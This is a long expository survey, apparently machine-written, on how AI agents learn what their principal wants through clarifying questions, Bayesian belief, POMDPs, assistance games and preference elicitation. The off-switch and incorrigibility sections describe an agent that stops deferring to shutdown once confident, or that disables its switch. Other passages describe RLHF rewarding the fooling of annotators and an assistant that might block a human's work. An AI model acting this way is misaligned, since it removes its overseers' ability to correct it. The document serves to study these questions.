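# Agents that find out what their principal wants before they act

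## Why requests leave things out and how an agent can fill the gaps

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, searching files or sending messages. People direct these agents in ordinary language, and ordinary requests leave out much of what the person wants. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives "send the report to the team" as an example of a request with missing context. If the person who types it belongs to a core team inside a larger department, "the team" could mean either group.

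An agent's principal is the person it acts for. The term comes from economics and law, and studies of a particular product or chatbot usually call this person the "user". The principal's intent is what they want from the request, including preferences and limits they did not state. In formulas, θ stands for this intent. A request is underspecified when it fits several intents that call for different actions. For example, a request to send a report to "the team" could mean the core team or the department, but it is not underspecified if both share one mailing list, because the agent would send the report to the same place either way.

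Context can also supply what a request leaves out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together do not determine the intended sequence of actions. A request that doesn't say which team it means can therefore be complete in a company that has only one. American law treats human agents in a similar way. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, reproduced by Open Casebook, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words specify or imply, as the agent reasonably understands those words and the principal's objectives when deciding how to act.

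### What people leave out, and why

People are right to leave many details out of their requests. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that a complete description of an image would have to specify every object, shadow and texture, and would be about as large as the image. Hardly anyone needs that much detail, but leaving out the details that matter does harm. Someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue should probably mention the table, and can leave the food to the assistant.

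Economists have found that complete contracts are routinely impossible or too expensive to write. Parties also leave some contracts open because they expect to learn more later. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies this work to AI. On this view, gaps in instructions are normal when delegating work, and better drafting can shrink them but not eliminate them.

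People also rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two speakers share. A colleague who attended the morning's meeting knows which team the principal meant. An agent usually starts with little or none of this shared knowledge (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*), and it makes generic assumptions instead.

Sometimes the principal does not know what to specify. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long reports. They compared the first and last versions of each query that a researcher rewrote after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope (a period, a place, a population),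 37% lacked precise terminology and 33% lacked preferences about the answer; some lacked more than one. Because the sample includes only queries that someone chose to rewrite, it is better evidence of what people omit than of how often they omit it.

Gaps are harder to fill when the principal does not yet know what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) contains an invented example in which a manager tells a colleague to look into the Henderson account by Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this was not what was needed, but cannot say what was. Over two more exchanges, the request changes to a call to the client, and then to a short summary for a meeting. Better wording at the start would not have helped, because the manager had not yet decided what to ask for.

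Gaps also differ in how they affect the work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by subject: the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on how the agent may do it. Each can be ambiguous or missing. In the running example, "the team" is ambiguous context, and an unstated rule that salary figures must stay inside the core team would be a missing constraint. The researchers removed or blurred such information in 48 computer tasks and ran them on 20 combinations of model and supporting software. Unclear goals cut the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points. Part of the drop in compliance comes from the design, since agents were scored on rules that nobody told them. The danger to a principal is still real, because they see a finished job and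 no sign that the agent broke a rule.

Requests can also leave the target unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used coding-agent configurations on instructions for running and maintaining software. When agents acted on the wrong system, the main cause was ambiguity about which system the instruction referred to. An office agent could make the same kind of error by sending a report to the wrong mailing list.

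### Four ways to learn intent

The agent can ask a clarifying question, which is a question to the principal about their intent, such as "Do you mean the core team or the whole department?" The principal is the one person who knows the answer, but answering takes some of their time.

The agent can also look up the answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) notes that the information a task needs may already be in the conversation, retrievable with tools, or known only to the user. Here the agent could check whom the principal addressed as "team" in earlier emails, or search its memory of past sessions. But some questions can't be settled by looking things up. In the paper's example, a shopping agent that finds a larger size in stock still does not know whether the customer wants to exchange for it. The paper's agent stores the user's replies word for word, separately from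 the facts it retrieves, so that it does not mistake one for the other.

A third way is to watch what the principal does. Shaikh and colleagues built a system that turns screenshots and other traces of computer use into statements about the person, each with a confidence level. After a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system can record that the user is invited (confidence 1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4). When 18 participants judged statements the system had drawn from their email, they rated 76% of them accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. But an agent can easily read too much into behaviour. A principal who sent the last three reports to the core team may have done so because they were drafts. The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) is explicitly instructed not to treat a recurring application or task as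 a preference.

Finally, the agent can act on its best guess and let the principal correct it. A correction is anything the principal says or does afterwards to show that the action wasn't what they intended. Much work with coding agents already happens this way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts. The pushback count includes reports that the code failed, so it overstates how often the agent misunderstood the user. Correction works better for actions that are easy to undo, such as editing a file, than for actions that can't be reliably reversed, such as emailing a whole department.

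A clarifying question is easy to confuse with a request for permission. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *AppWorld-UL* with the example of a shopping agent. If the agent is told to return "the shirt I bought last week" and finds several shirts, it has to ask a clarifying question, because there are several possible actions and only the user can choose among them. If the agent knows which shirt to buy but the price has risen, there is only one possible action, and the agent needs permission to take it. "May I send this to the core team now?" is also a request for permission.

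Whether an agent needs permission often depends on the type of action, however sure the agent is about what its principal wants. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the product needs permission to run shell commands or edit files, and separately asks for clarification as needed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), clarifying vague or incomplete requests made up 13% of the reasons Claude Code stopped work, and getting approval made up 11%. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches, though such a choice may not concern intent. A permission request can expose a misreading, but only if the principal reads it closely enough to notice, for example, that the recipients are wrong.

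### Belief and Bayes' rule

However the agent learns, it needs a way to combine new evidence with what it already knew. Usually it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible intent, and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose that before opening the report, the agent gives the core team a probability of 0.7 and the department 0.3. These starting values are the prior. The agent then finds that the report is marked "confidential".

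How much this matters depends on how likely the marking would be under each intent. Say that 60% of the reports this principal wants sent to the core team carry it, and 20% of those for the department. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

P(θ | evidence) = P(evidence | θ) × P(θ) ÷ [sum of P(evidence | θ′) × P(θ′) over all intents θ′]

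| Intent | Prior | Probability of the marking | Product | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core team | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 ÷ 0.48 = 0.875 |
| Whole department | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 ÷ 0.48 = 0.125 |

The probability that the principal means the core team rises from 0.7 to 0.875. The marking is three times as likely under that intent as under the other, so the odds go from 7 to 3 up to 7 to 1. Only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters, so likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.1 would have had the same effect. A clue that is equally likely under both intents leaves the odds unchanged.

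The agent uses the same rule to weigh answers, search results, observed habits and corrections. A plain answer from the principal, such as "just the core team", is very strong evidence, because hardly anyone who meant the department would say that. Silence after the agent has sent the report is weak evidence that the agent chose correctly, since the principal may not have looked at it.

A real request can have many possible intents, and the agent isn't told how likely each one is. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model write out a handful of candidate intents and score how well each fits the conversation so far. They use these scores in place of the probabilities in Bayes' rule. They don't use the model's own probabilities for the text because irrelevant features such as typos and length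 often affect them. This approximation is weak when the candidates leave out the true intent. If the principal meant the client's team and no candidate mentions the client, evidence can only move probability among wrong answers until the model proposes a new candidate.

### Deciding with part of the picture hidden

The agent must still decide how to act on its belief, and the standard mathematical model for that choice is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the situation changes step by step as the agent acts, and the agent receives rewards for good results and penalties along the way, but it cannot see everything that matters. It receives observations, keeps a belief about the hidden part, and chooses each action based on that belief.

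In the example, the agent can see the report, the address book and the conversation, but which group the principal meant is hidden. The agent's actions include asking, searching old emails and sending the report to either group, and its observations are the replies and search results. The reward depends on whether the right people receive the report, minus any trouble the exchange causes the principal. An action can be worth taking purely for the information it provides. Asking a question is one such action, and so is sending the report if the principal can reply with a correction.

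Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive this model from an assistance game, in which a human and an agent share a goal that only the human knows at first. Once they assume how the human replies, the agent's side of the game becomes a POMDP. Solving it exactly is infeasible for open-ended conversation, so their agent looks one step ahead. The model draws θ once, before the first message, and keeps it fixed. That assumption doesn't hold for the manager with the Henderson account, or for a shopper who changes the order after learning that a size is out of stock.

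### Simulated users

To test any of this, experimenters need to know the principal's intent. Real people rarely write out their intent in full, and training an agent can take many thousands of conversations, so researchers often use a simulated user, a language model that receives a hidden intent and plays the principal.

Researchers usually create an incomplete request by removing something from a complete task. M R and colleagues split a detailed image description into separate facts, hide some of them, and rewrite the rest as a natural request. They give the simulated user the full description and tell it to answer only what the assistant asks. They can then count how many of the hidden facts the assistant recovered. Chen and colleagues give their simulated user a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user deflects, for example by telling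 the agent to decide for itself. In the report example, the simulated user would have the details "core team, by email", and the agent would see only "send the report to the team".

Some evidence suggests that these stand-ins resemble real queries and users. When Wen and colleagues asked a language model to tell their artificially shortened queries from ones people had written, it was right 58% and 54% of the time in two runs, close to guessing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with their simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Neither check covers how people feel about being asked a fifth question, or whether the question changes what they want. A simulated user normally has a fixed intent and answers however many questions it is asked, although M R and colleagues also train with versions that stop answering.

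Four views of how an agent should proceed build on these ideas: treat the task as an assistance game, interview the principal first with well-chosen questions, ask only when the answer is worth the burden of asking, or act first and accept corrections. They differ on whether agents ask about what matters, whether training can teach them to, how much questions burden the people who answer, and when a question changes or steers what people say they want.

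## Assistance games, where uncertainty about the goal gives a reason to ask

An assistance game has two players, a human and an agent, who share one reward function. The reward depends on what the human wants, which only the human knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and colleagues, who developed the idea at the University of California, Berkeley, propose it as a general model for AI systems that serve people. An agent that is unsure what the human wants does better on average by finding out, so it has a reason to ask, watch and accept correction without its designers having to program these behaviours separately. It gains nothing from asking when it already knows the answer, such as which team should get the report.

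Chatbots are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gives them less reason to ask. Annotators compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this discourages clarifying questions, because the model learns to produce single responses that earn high ratings. RLHF also rewards responses that fool the annotator. In an assistance game, fooling the principal earns nothing, because the reward depends on what the principal wants rather than how they rate the result.

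### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to repair an older method. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is close to optimal, and works out which reward function would explain it. An agent that adopted this function as its own after watching people make coffee would want coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the agent the permanent objective of serving the person. A harder problem is that the older method has no place for teaching or questions. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is not teaching anyone how to do it. A person who wanted the agent to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the agent might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

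The 2016 paper defines a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, now usually called an assistance game, by these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | The report, the address book, the messages so far |
| A^H and A^R | The actions open to the human and to the agent | Writing a message; searching, asking or sending |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | What happens to the files and mailboxes |
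| Θ | The possible intents θ | Core team, whole department |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | High if the right people get the report |
| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting state and θ | 0.7 for the core team, 0.3 for the department |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | Makes later rewards count for less |

Chance first draws a starting state and an intent from P₀. The human sees the intent and the agent doesn't, though both know P₀. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that makes the expected total of discounted rewards as large as possible:

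E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ]

Because the players share this total, the human also has a reason to teach the agent. In an example from the paper, a person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to them and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the agent watches. The agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose every value of θ is equally likely at the start and the true value is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A person who ignored the agent would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The agent would conclude that they clearly prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they get only 1, but the agent can infer that they value both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 from their own production and gains 3.2 from the agent's.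 When both reason this way, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An agent that assumed people always act as if they were alone would misread their choices.

### From a game to a POMDP

Finding the best policies for two players who know different things is usually extremely hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only thing the human knows and the agent doesn't. They replace the players with one imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each of them a policy. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so the agent has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and its belief about θ.

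Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a different reduction for language agents, which fixes in advance how the human would act under each intent. The human then becomes part of the agent's environment, and the agent's best policy is the best response to that assumed human. The solution is therefore only guaranteed to be good for people who behave as the designers assumed.

### Asking at the right time

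The POMDP lets one policy decide both what to learn and what to do. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares this with reward learning, in which the system first learns a reward function from human feedback and a separate process then chooses actions that score well on it. Such a system has to ask its questions before it acts, when it can't yet know which of them will matter.

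An assistance agent can make plans that depend on an answer it doesn't have yet. In the paper's kitchen example, it has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, without knowing which filling they like. Every pie needs dough, so it makes the dough and leaves the filling until the person can answer. An office agent could similarly finish formatting the report while its principal is in a meeting, but wait to send it. It could also leave some questions until they become relevant, such as asking whether to shorten the report only if it exceeds an attachment limit.

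Besides asking, such an agent can look for evidence of what people want in its surroundings. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, shows that a place where people have been living or working already reflects their preferences. In an interview with the podcast host Robin Chauhan, Shah gives the example of vases on a table. Vases break easily, so if they are still intact, someone is probably taking care not to break them. The dissertation finds this kind of evidence especially useful for learning what should stay unchanged, which people often forget to mention. An assistance agent would look for such evidence because doing so helps it earn reward.

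### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to an agent that could prevent a human from switching it off. The agent is considering one action but doesn't know its value to the human, U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. In everyday work, waiting would be a request for permission, but here the human's reply also gives the agent information about what the human wants.

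Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so an agent that couldn't consult anyone would do nothing and get 0. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for that human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, they allow a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Waiting is still the best option, with a value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But if the agent becomes 95% confident that the action is good, it stops deferring, because acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting for the same human is worth 7.4.

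| Agent's choice | 60% confident the action is good | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Deferring is better than acting at once when the human stops a bad action, and worse when the human stops a good one. At 95% confidence, the expected gain from deferring is 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9, so the agent acts at once. With these payoffs and this error rate, the agent defers only when its confidence is below about 89%. At 95% confidence, it would defer only if the human made mistakes less than about 9.5% of the time.

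Asking for an opinion without handing over the decision doesn't help much either. Suppose the 95% confident agent asks, and the human says no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good falls from 0.95 to about 0.83. Going ahead is still worth about 4.8, so the agent would act anyway, and asking has no value to it. At 60% confidence, a refusal lowers the probability to about 0.27, so the agent would stop.

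The paper proves that, in general, waiting for a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage over the best alternative is the smaller of the expected benefit from good actions and the expected harm from bad ones. At 60% confidence these are 6 and 8, so the advantage is 6. If the agent is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs.

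The human's choice must also depend on what they want. If a random event such as lightning might switch the agent off, waiting gives a random mixture of acting and stopping, which can't beat the better of the two.

For imperfect humans, the paper assumes that mistakes are more common when less is at stake. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting, Δ, is:

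Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the human's decisions track what is good for them. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if the human intervened at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this balance with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

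Designers might try to keep an agent deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, this makes the agent more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. The agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. In the model, the human's decision is also the agent's only source of information. If it had other sources, it could have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself whether to act.

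### Solving a larger game

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A human sees a plan of a house and builds it on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The assistant helps without seeing the plan, and more than 10^400 goals are possible. A correct change to a block earns both players +1, and an incorrect one earns them −1. Digging the foundation requires little knowledge of the plan, while decorating requires a lot.

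The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy based on the rewards it earns. The resulting assistant could build a house when it knew the plan, but hardly helped when it didn't. The reward was noisy, partly because it also depended on the human's moves. A sensible guess about the plan could also be wrong and lose a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then rewarded it only for its own moves, which helped a little. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the human from building and doing the work itself.

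Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires knowing what each move will lead to and how much reward it will bring. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict them. One output gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house, which serves as the assistant's belief about θ. Another predicts the human's next action. The other two give promising moves and estimate future reward, as in AlphaZero. The search uses all four to choose an action.

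The researchers tested each assistant in 1,000 games on houses it had not seen in training, with a simulated human trained to imitate real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, most helpful version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

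The trained assistant did just as well without search, using only the network's suggested moves. Its advantage over PPO therefore came from better training, not from extra computation during the game.

How the human was simulated also mattered. Simulated players trained only to earn reward built much faster than people do and predicted their moves badly. Those trained only to imitate people predicted moves well but built too slowly. The most useful model combined imitation with planning, using data from only 18 games by five people. After ten minutes it had completed 75% of a house, compared with 80% for real players.

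With this simulated human, the team compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. The simulated human needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The team did not include a full RLHF assistant because annotators find it hard to judge single moves such as stepping left or right.

The team tested the assistants with real people, who built the same house several times under different conditions. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Some praised how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others that were wrong for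 the same reason.

The assistant in this game can move, place blocks and break them, but it can't speak. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn intent from behaviour and corrections while it works, but only indirect evidence about clarifying questions. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to extend the method to chatbots. Messages would count as actions, and written task descriptions would count as goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect a model trained this way to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation.

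### Two theoretical results from 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and have no shared language at first. In each round, the human sees a new intent and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, so the action has to be useful in itself and also signal what the human wants. Over time, the two learn what each other's actions mean.

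The paper measures success by assistance regret, the gap between what the two players earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. Finding that best pair is hard because the number of possible pairs grows exponentially with the number of intents and human actions. With five intents, four human actions and three assistant actions, there are 4⁵ × 3⁴ = 82,944 pairs. The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward. The upper bound on their average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds, or as the inverse square root if the players agree on a code in advance. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

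This is a limit on the worst case, and an ordinary office task may be much easier. The positive result also depends on strong assumptions. The human has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, and the assistant has to see how much reward each round brought. Intents can change from round to round, but not in response to what happened earlier, so the guarantee doesn't cover a principal whose wishes change because of how the agent behaved. Without that restriction, there are proven fundamental limits to learning.

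Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask when a single human action is enough to reveal the goal. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and a robot will each add one. The target shape has either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants both at the side, but the robot gives that goal a probability of only 0.2.

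The human places a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people act as though they were alone, this is weak evidence, because half the people who wanted the other shape would also have started there. The robot's probability for the correct shape rises only from 0.2 to 1/3, so it places its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would have led to the wrong shape too, so the human could not have prevented the mistake. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the correct shape is below 1/3.

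The robot can do better by assuming that the human anticipates how it will interpret their moves. Someone who wants one block on top would place it there, since that makes their goal obvious. So if the human places a block at the side, the robot can be almost certain after that one move that they want both blocks there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution when every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the human. Many requests don't meet those conditions. People would naturally type "Send the report to the team" with either intent, so the agent would still have to look for other evidence or ask.

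### When the agent misunderstands how people behave

An agent that learns from people's actions has to assume how those actions relate to what the people want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) tests what happens when these assumptions are wrong because people are still discovering what they like. For example, someone arranging a desk may try several layouts before settling on one. An agent that treats the first few as firm preferences will misjudge what the person wants.

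Their model is a game with four options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, the human suggests an option, and the agent chooses that option or another. Only the human sees the reward. The researchers simulated several ways in which a human might learn, and trained an agent to assist each kind of learner. They also paired the agents with kinds of learner they weren't trained to assist. In 16 of these 30 mismatched pairs, the human did worse with help than without it. Agents that assumed the human already knew the best option and only made occasional slips reduced the reward of four of the five kinds of learner.

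The simulated humans who learned best on their own weren't always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an option after it gives a reward and switch after it doesn't. This strategy performs poorly alone, but it lets the agent infer from each choice exactly what the human just experienced. With help, simulated humans using this strategy came close to the performance of the best unassisted strategy. In the version of the game where the agent could act first, it also learned to try out options on the human's behalf.

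The simulated humans in this experiment were all simple programs, so it shows that a wrong model can make help harmful, but not how often this would happen with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues partly answer that question, since their assistant helped real players after training with a model based on data from five people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address the worry that a robot which expects people to signal their goals will be misled by people who don't. They argue that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. Their evidence is a mathematical example with two goals, and they didn't test it with people.

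### Deference that ends with confidence

The agent in the off-switch example stopped deferring at 95% confidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this general problem "fully updated deference". Once an agent has learned everything it thinks it can from people, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them stop it. If it has reached the wrong conclusion, it will resist correction when people most need to correct it.

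Defenders of assistance games answer that an agent with accurate beliefs does no harm when it stops deferring, because by then it knows what people want, including how much they want to stay in control. For ordinary tasks, a principal would also want the agent to stop deferring at some point, since an assistant that never became confident would keep asking questions.

The disagreement is about whether designers can ensure that the agent's beliefs are accurate. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey constructs cases in which the designers misspecify the possible reward functions and the agent loses its reason to obey a shutdown command. Bayes' rule can't repair such a mistake, because an intent that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. If the principal meant the client's team and the agent never considered that possibility, the principal could object repeatedly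 and the agent might conclude that the principal is bad at answering questions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised part of this problem in the off-switch paper, where they warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. They advise representing uncertainty accurately, but Carey's cases show how much depends on doing so. A fixed rule that some actions always need permission, like the rules in Claude Code, offers protection regardless of the agent's confidence. The rule has to come from outside the game, because a sufficiently confident agent would see no benefit in following it.

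### More than one principal

Agents often serve several people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that the people then no longer share a reward function with the agent. The agent tries to maximise some combination of everyone's interests, but each person cares about their own, so people have a reason to misreport what they want.

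Suppose an agent schedules a meeting halfway between the times two people say they prefer. If one wants 10:00, the other wants 14:00, and both answer honestly, the meeting is at noon. If the second person claims to want 18:00, the meeting moves to 14:00, the time they wanted. Fickinger and colleagues built a program that manipulates an agent in much the same way. It searches for a demonstration that, when averaged with the other person's, will make the agent behave as the manipulator wants. In their test, honesty worked best when the two people had similar preferences, but not when their preferences conflicted.

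The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that voting systems can't generally prevent strategic voting. Fickinger and colleagues apply the result to agents that learn from demonstrations. If people care mainly about what the agent will do later, then under any deterministic system, at least one person's best strategy will depend on what others do, unless the system allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide.

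To make lying less attractive, the paper proposes that people take turns controlling the system and live with the results of their choices. In the scheduling example, someone who falsely claimed to prefer 18:00 would have to attend some meetings at that time. This reduces the incentive to mislead but doesn't always remove it. It offers little protection when the agent asks people what they want, because typing a false answer carries no penalty.

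Even with one principal, a shared reward function doesn't rule out every conflict. When the agent and the human can each observe only part of the world, the agent may gain by influencing what the human sees.

### Does the idea carry over to large learned models?

Shah helped develop the framework but doubts that it would make advanced AI safe if such AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. In an assistance game, the designers specify an agent that keeps and updates a belief about what people want, whereas in deep learning they specify a training process, which produces a program that nobody designed. Many programs could behave well on the training examples, but only some would reason about what people want and how uncertain that is, and the designers have no reliable way to choose between them. Shah would be more enthusiastic about the framework if advanced AI were coming from explicit planning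 or search.

AssistanceZero avoids part of this problem because its designers gave the network a separate output for the belief about θ and trained that output to be accurate. They could do this because every goal in the game is a grid of blocks, which they could write down and check. A principal's intent for a report has no such format, and the written candidates that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use instead may not include the actual intent.

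In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell treats assistance games mainly as a tool for analysing how people communicate goals to AI systems. Shah's objection doesn't rule out that use, because people can still use the mathematics to work out when a question would help, whatever kind of system has to ask it. The objection is a more serious problem for the plan to train chatbots by having them play the game. A chatbot could earn high rewards by learning which kinds of request usually call for a question, without keeping track of what it doesn't know. In training, its questions would look the same as those of a chatbot that did keep track, and the difference would appear only on requests unlike those it was trained on.

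## Interviewing the principal first with well-chosen questions

An agent in an assistance game learns its principal's preferences while it works. In active preference elicitation, the agent interviews its principal before starting, choosing questions that reveal those preferences in as few steps as possible. The argument for this is that people can't write down everything they want, but they can answer good questions about it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis. They may not think to say whether they follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, but the agent could find out with one question.

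### From decision support to robots

The approach is older than language models. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) considered software that makes or recommends decisions for a particular person, such as which product to choose on a website or which medical treatment to have. The hidden part of the POMDP is the person's utility function, which gives every possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. At each step, the software either asks a question or makes its decision, which ends the process.

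Its questions are "standard gambles", in which the person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst outcome otherwise. Suppose a traveller would rather have a flight with one stop than a 70% chance of a direct flight and a 30% chance of being stranded overnight. The one-stop flight is then worth at least 0.7 to them, on a scale where being stranded is 0 and the direct flight is 1. The model allows for mistaken answers and gives each question a penalty based on how hard it is to answer.

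Boutilier observed that software can usually make the best decision without knowing a person's full preferences. Some outcomes can't happen in the current situation, so their values don't matter, and others hardly affect the choice. In Boutilier's model, the software plans whole sequences of questions, because two answers together can change a decision that neither would change alone.

Questions about gambles are hard to answer, and in robotics even simpler questions can be hard. Few people can demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or say how many points it deserves. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare two possible trajectories. Their system tracks which reward functions are still plausible and constructs two trajectories for which the person's choice should rule out as many of these functions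 as possible. In a driving simulation, it found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions and methods that didn't construct new trajectories. The team also tested it with real people.

A person who is asked to make a comparison isn't told what the robot is trying to learn. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps. In its user study, a robot had to keep a mug of coffee upright and close to the table while avoiding a laptop and a person. Each participant tried four versions of the interview. In some versions, participants got an explanation of which feature the robot was unsure about before they made ten comparisons.

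### Entropy and expected information gain

To compare possible questions, an agent needs a measure of how uncertain it is. The usual measure is entropy, in bits:

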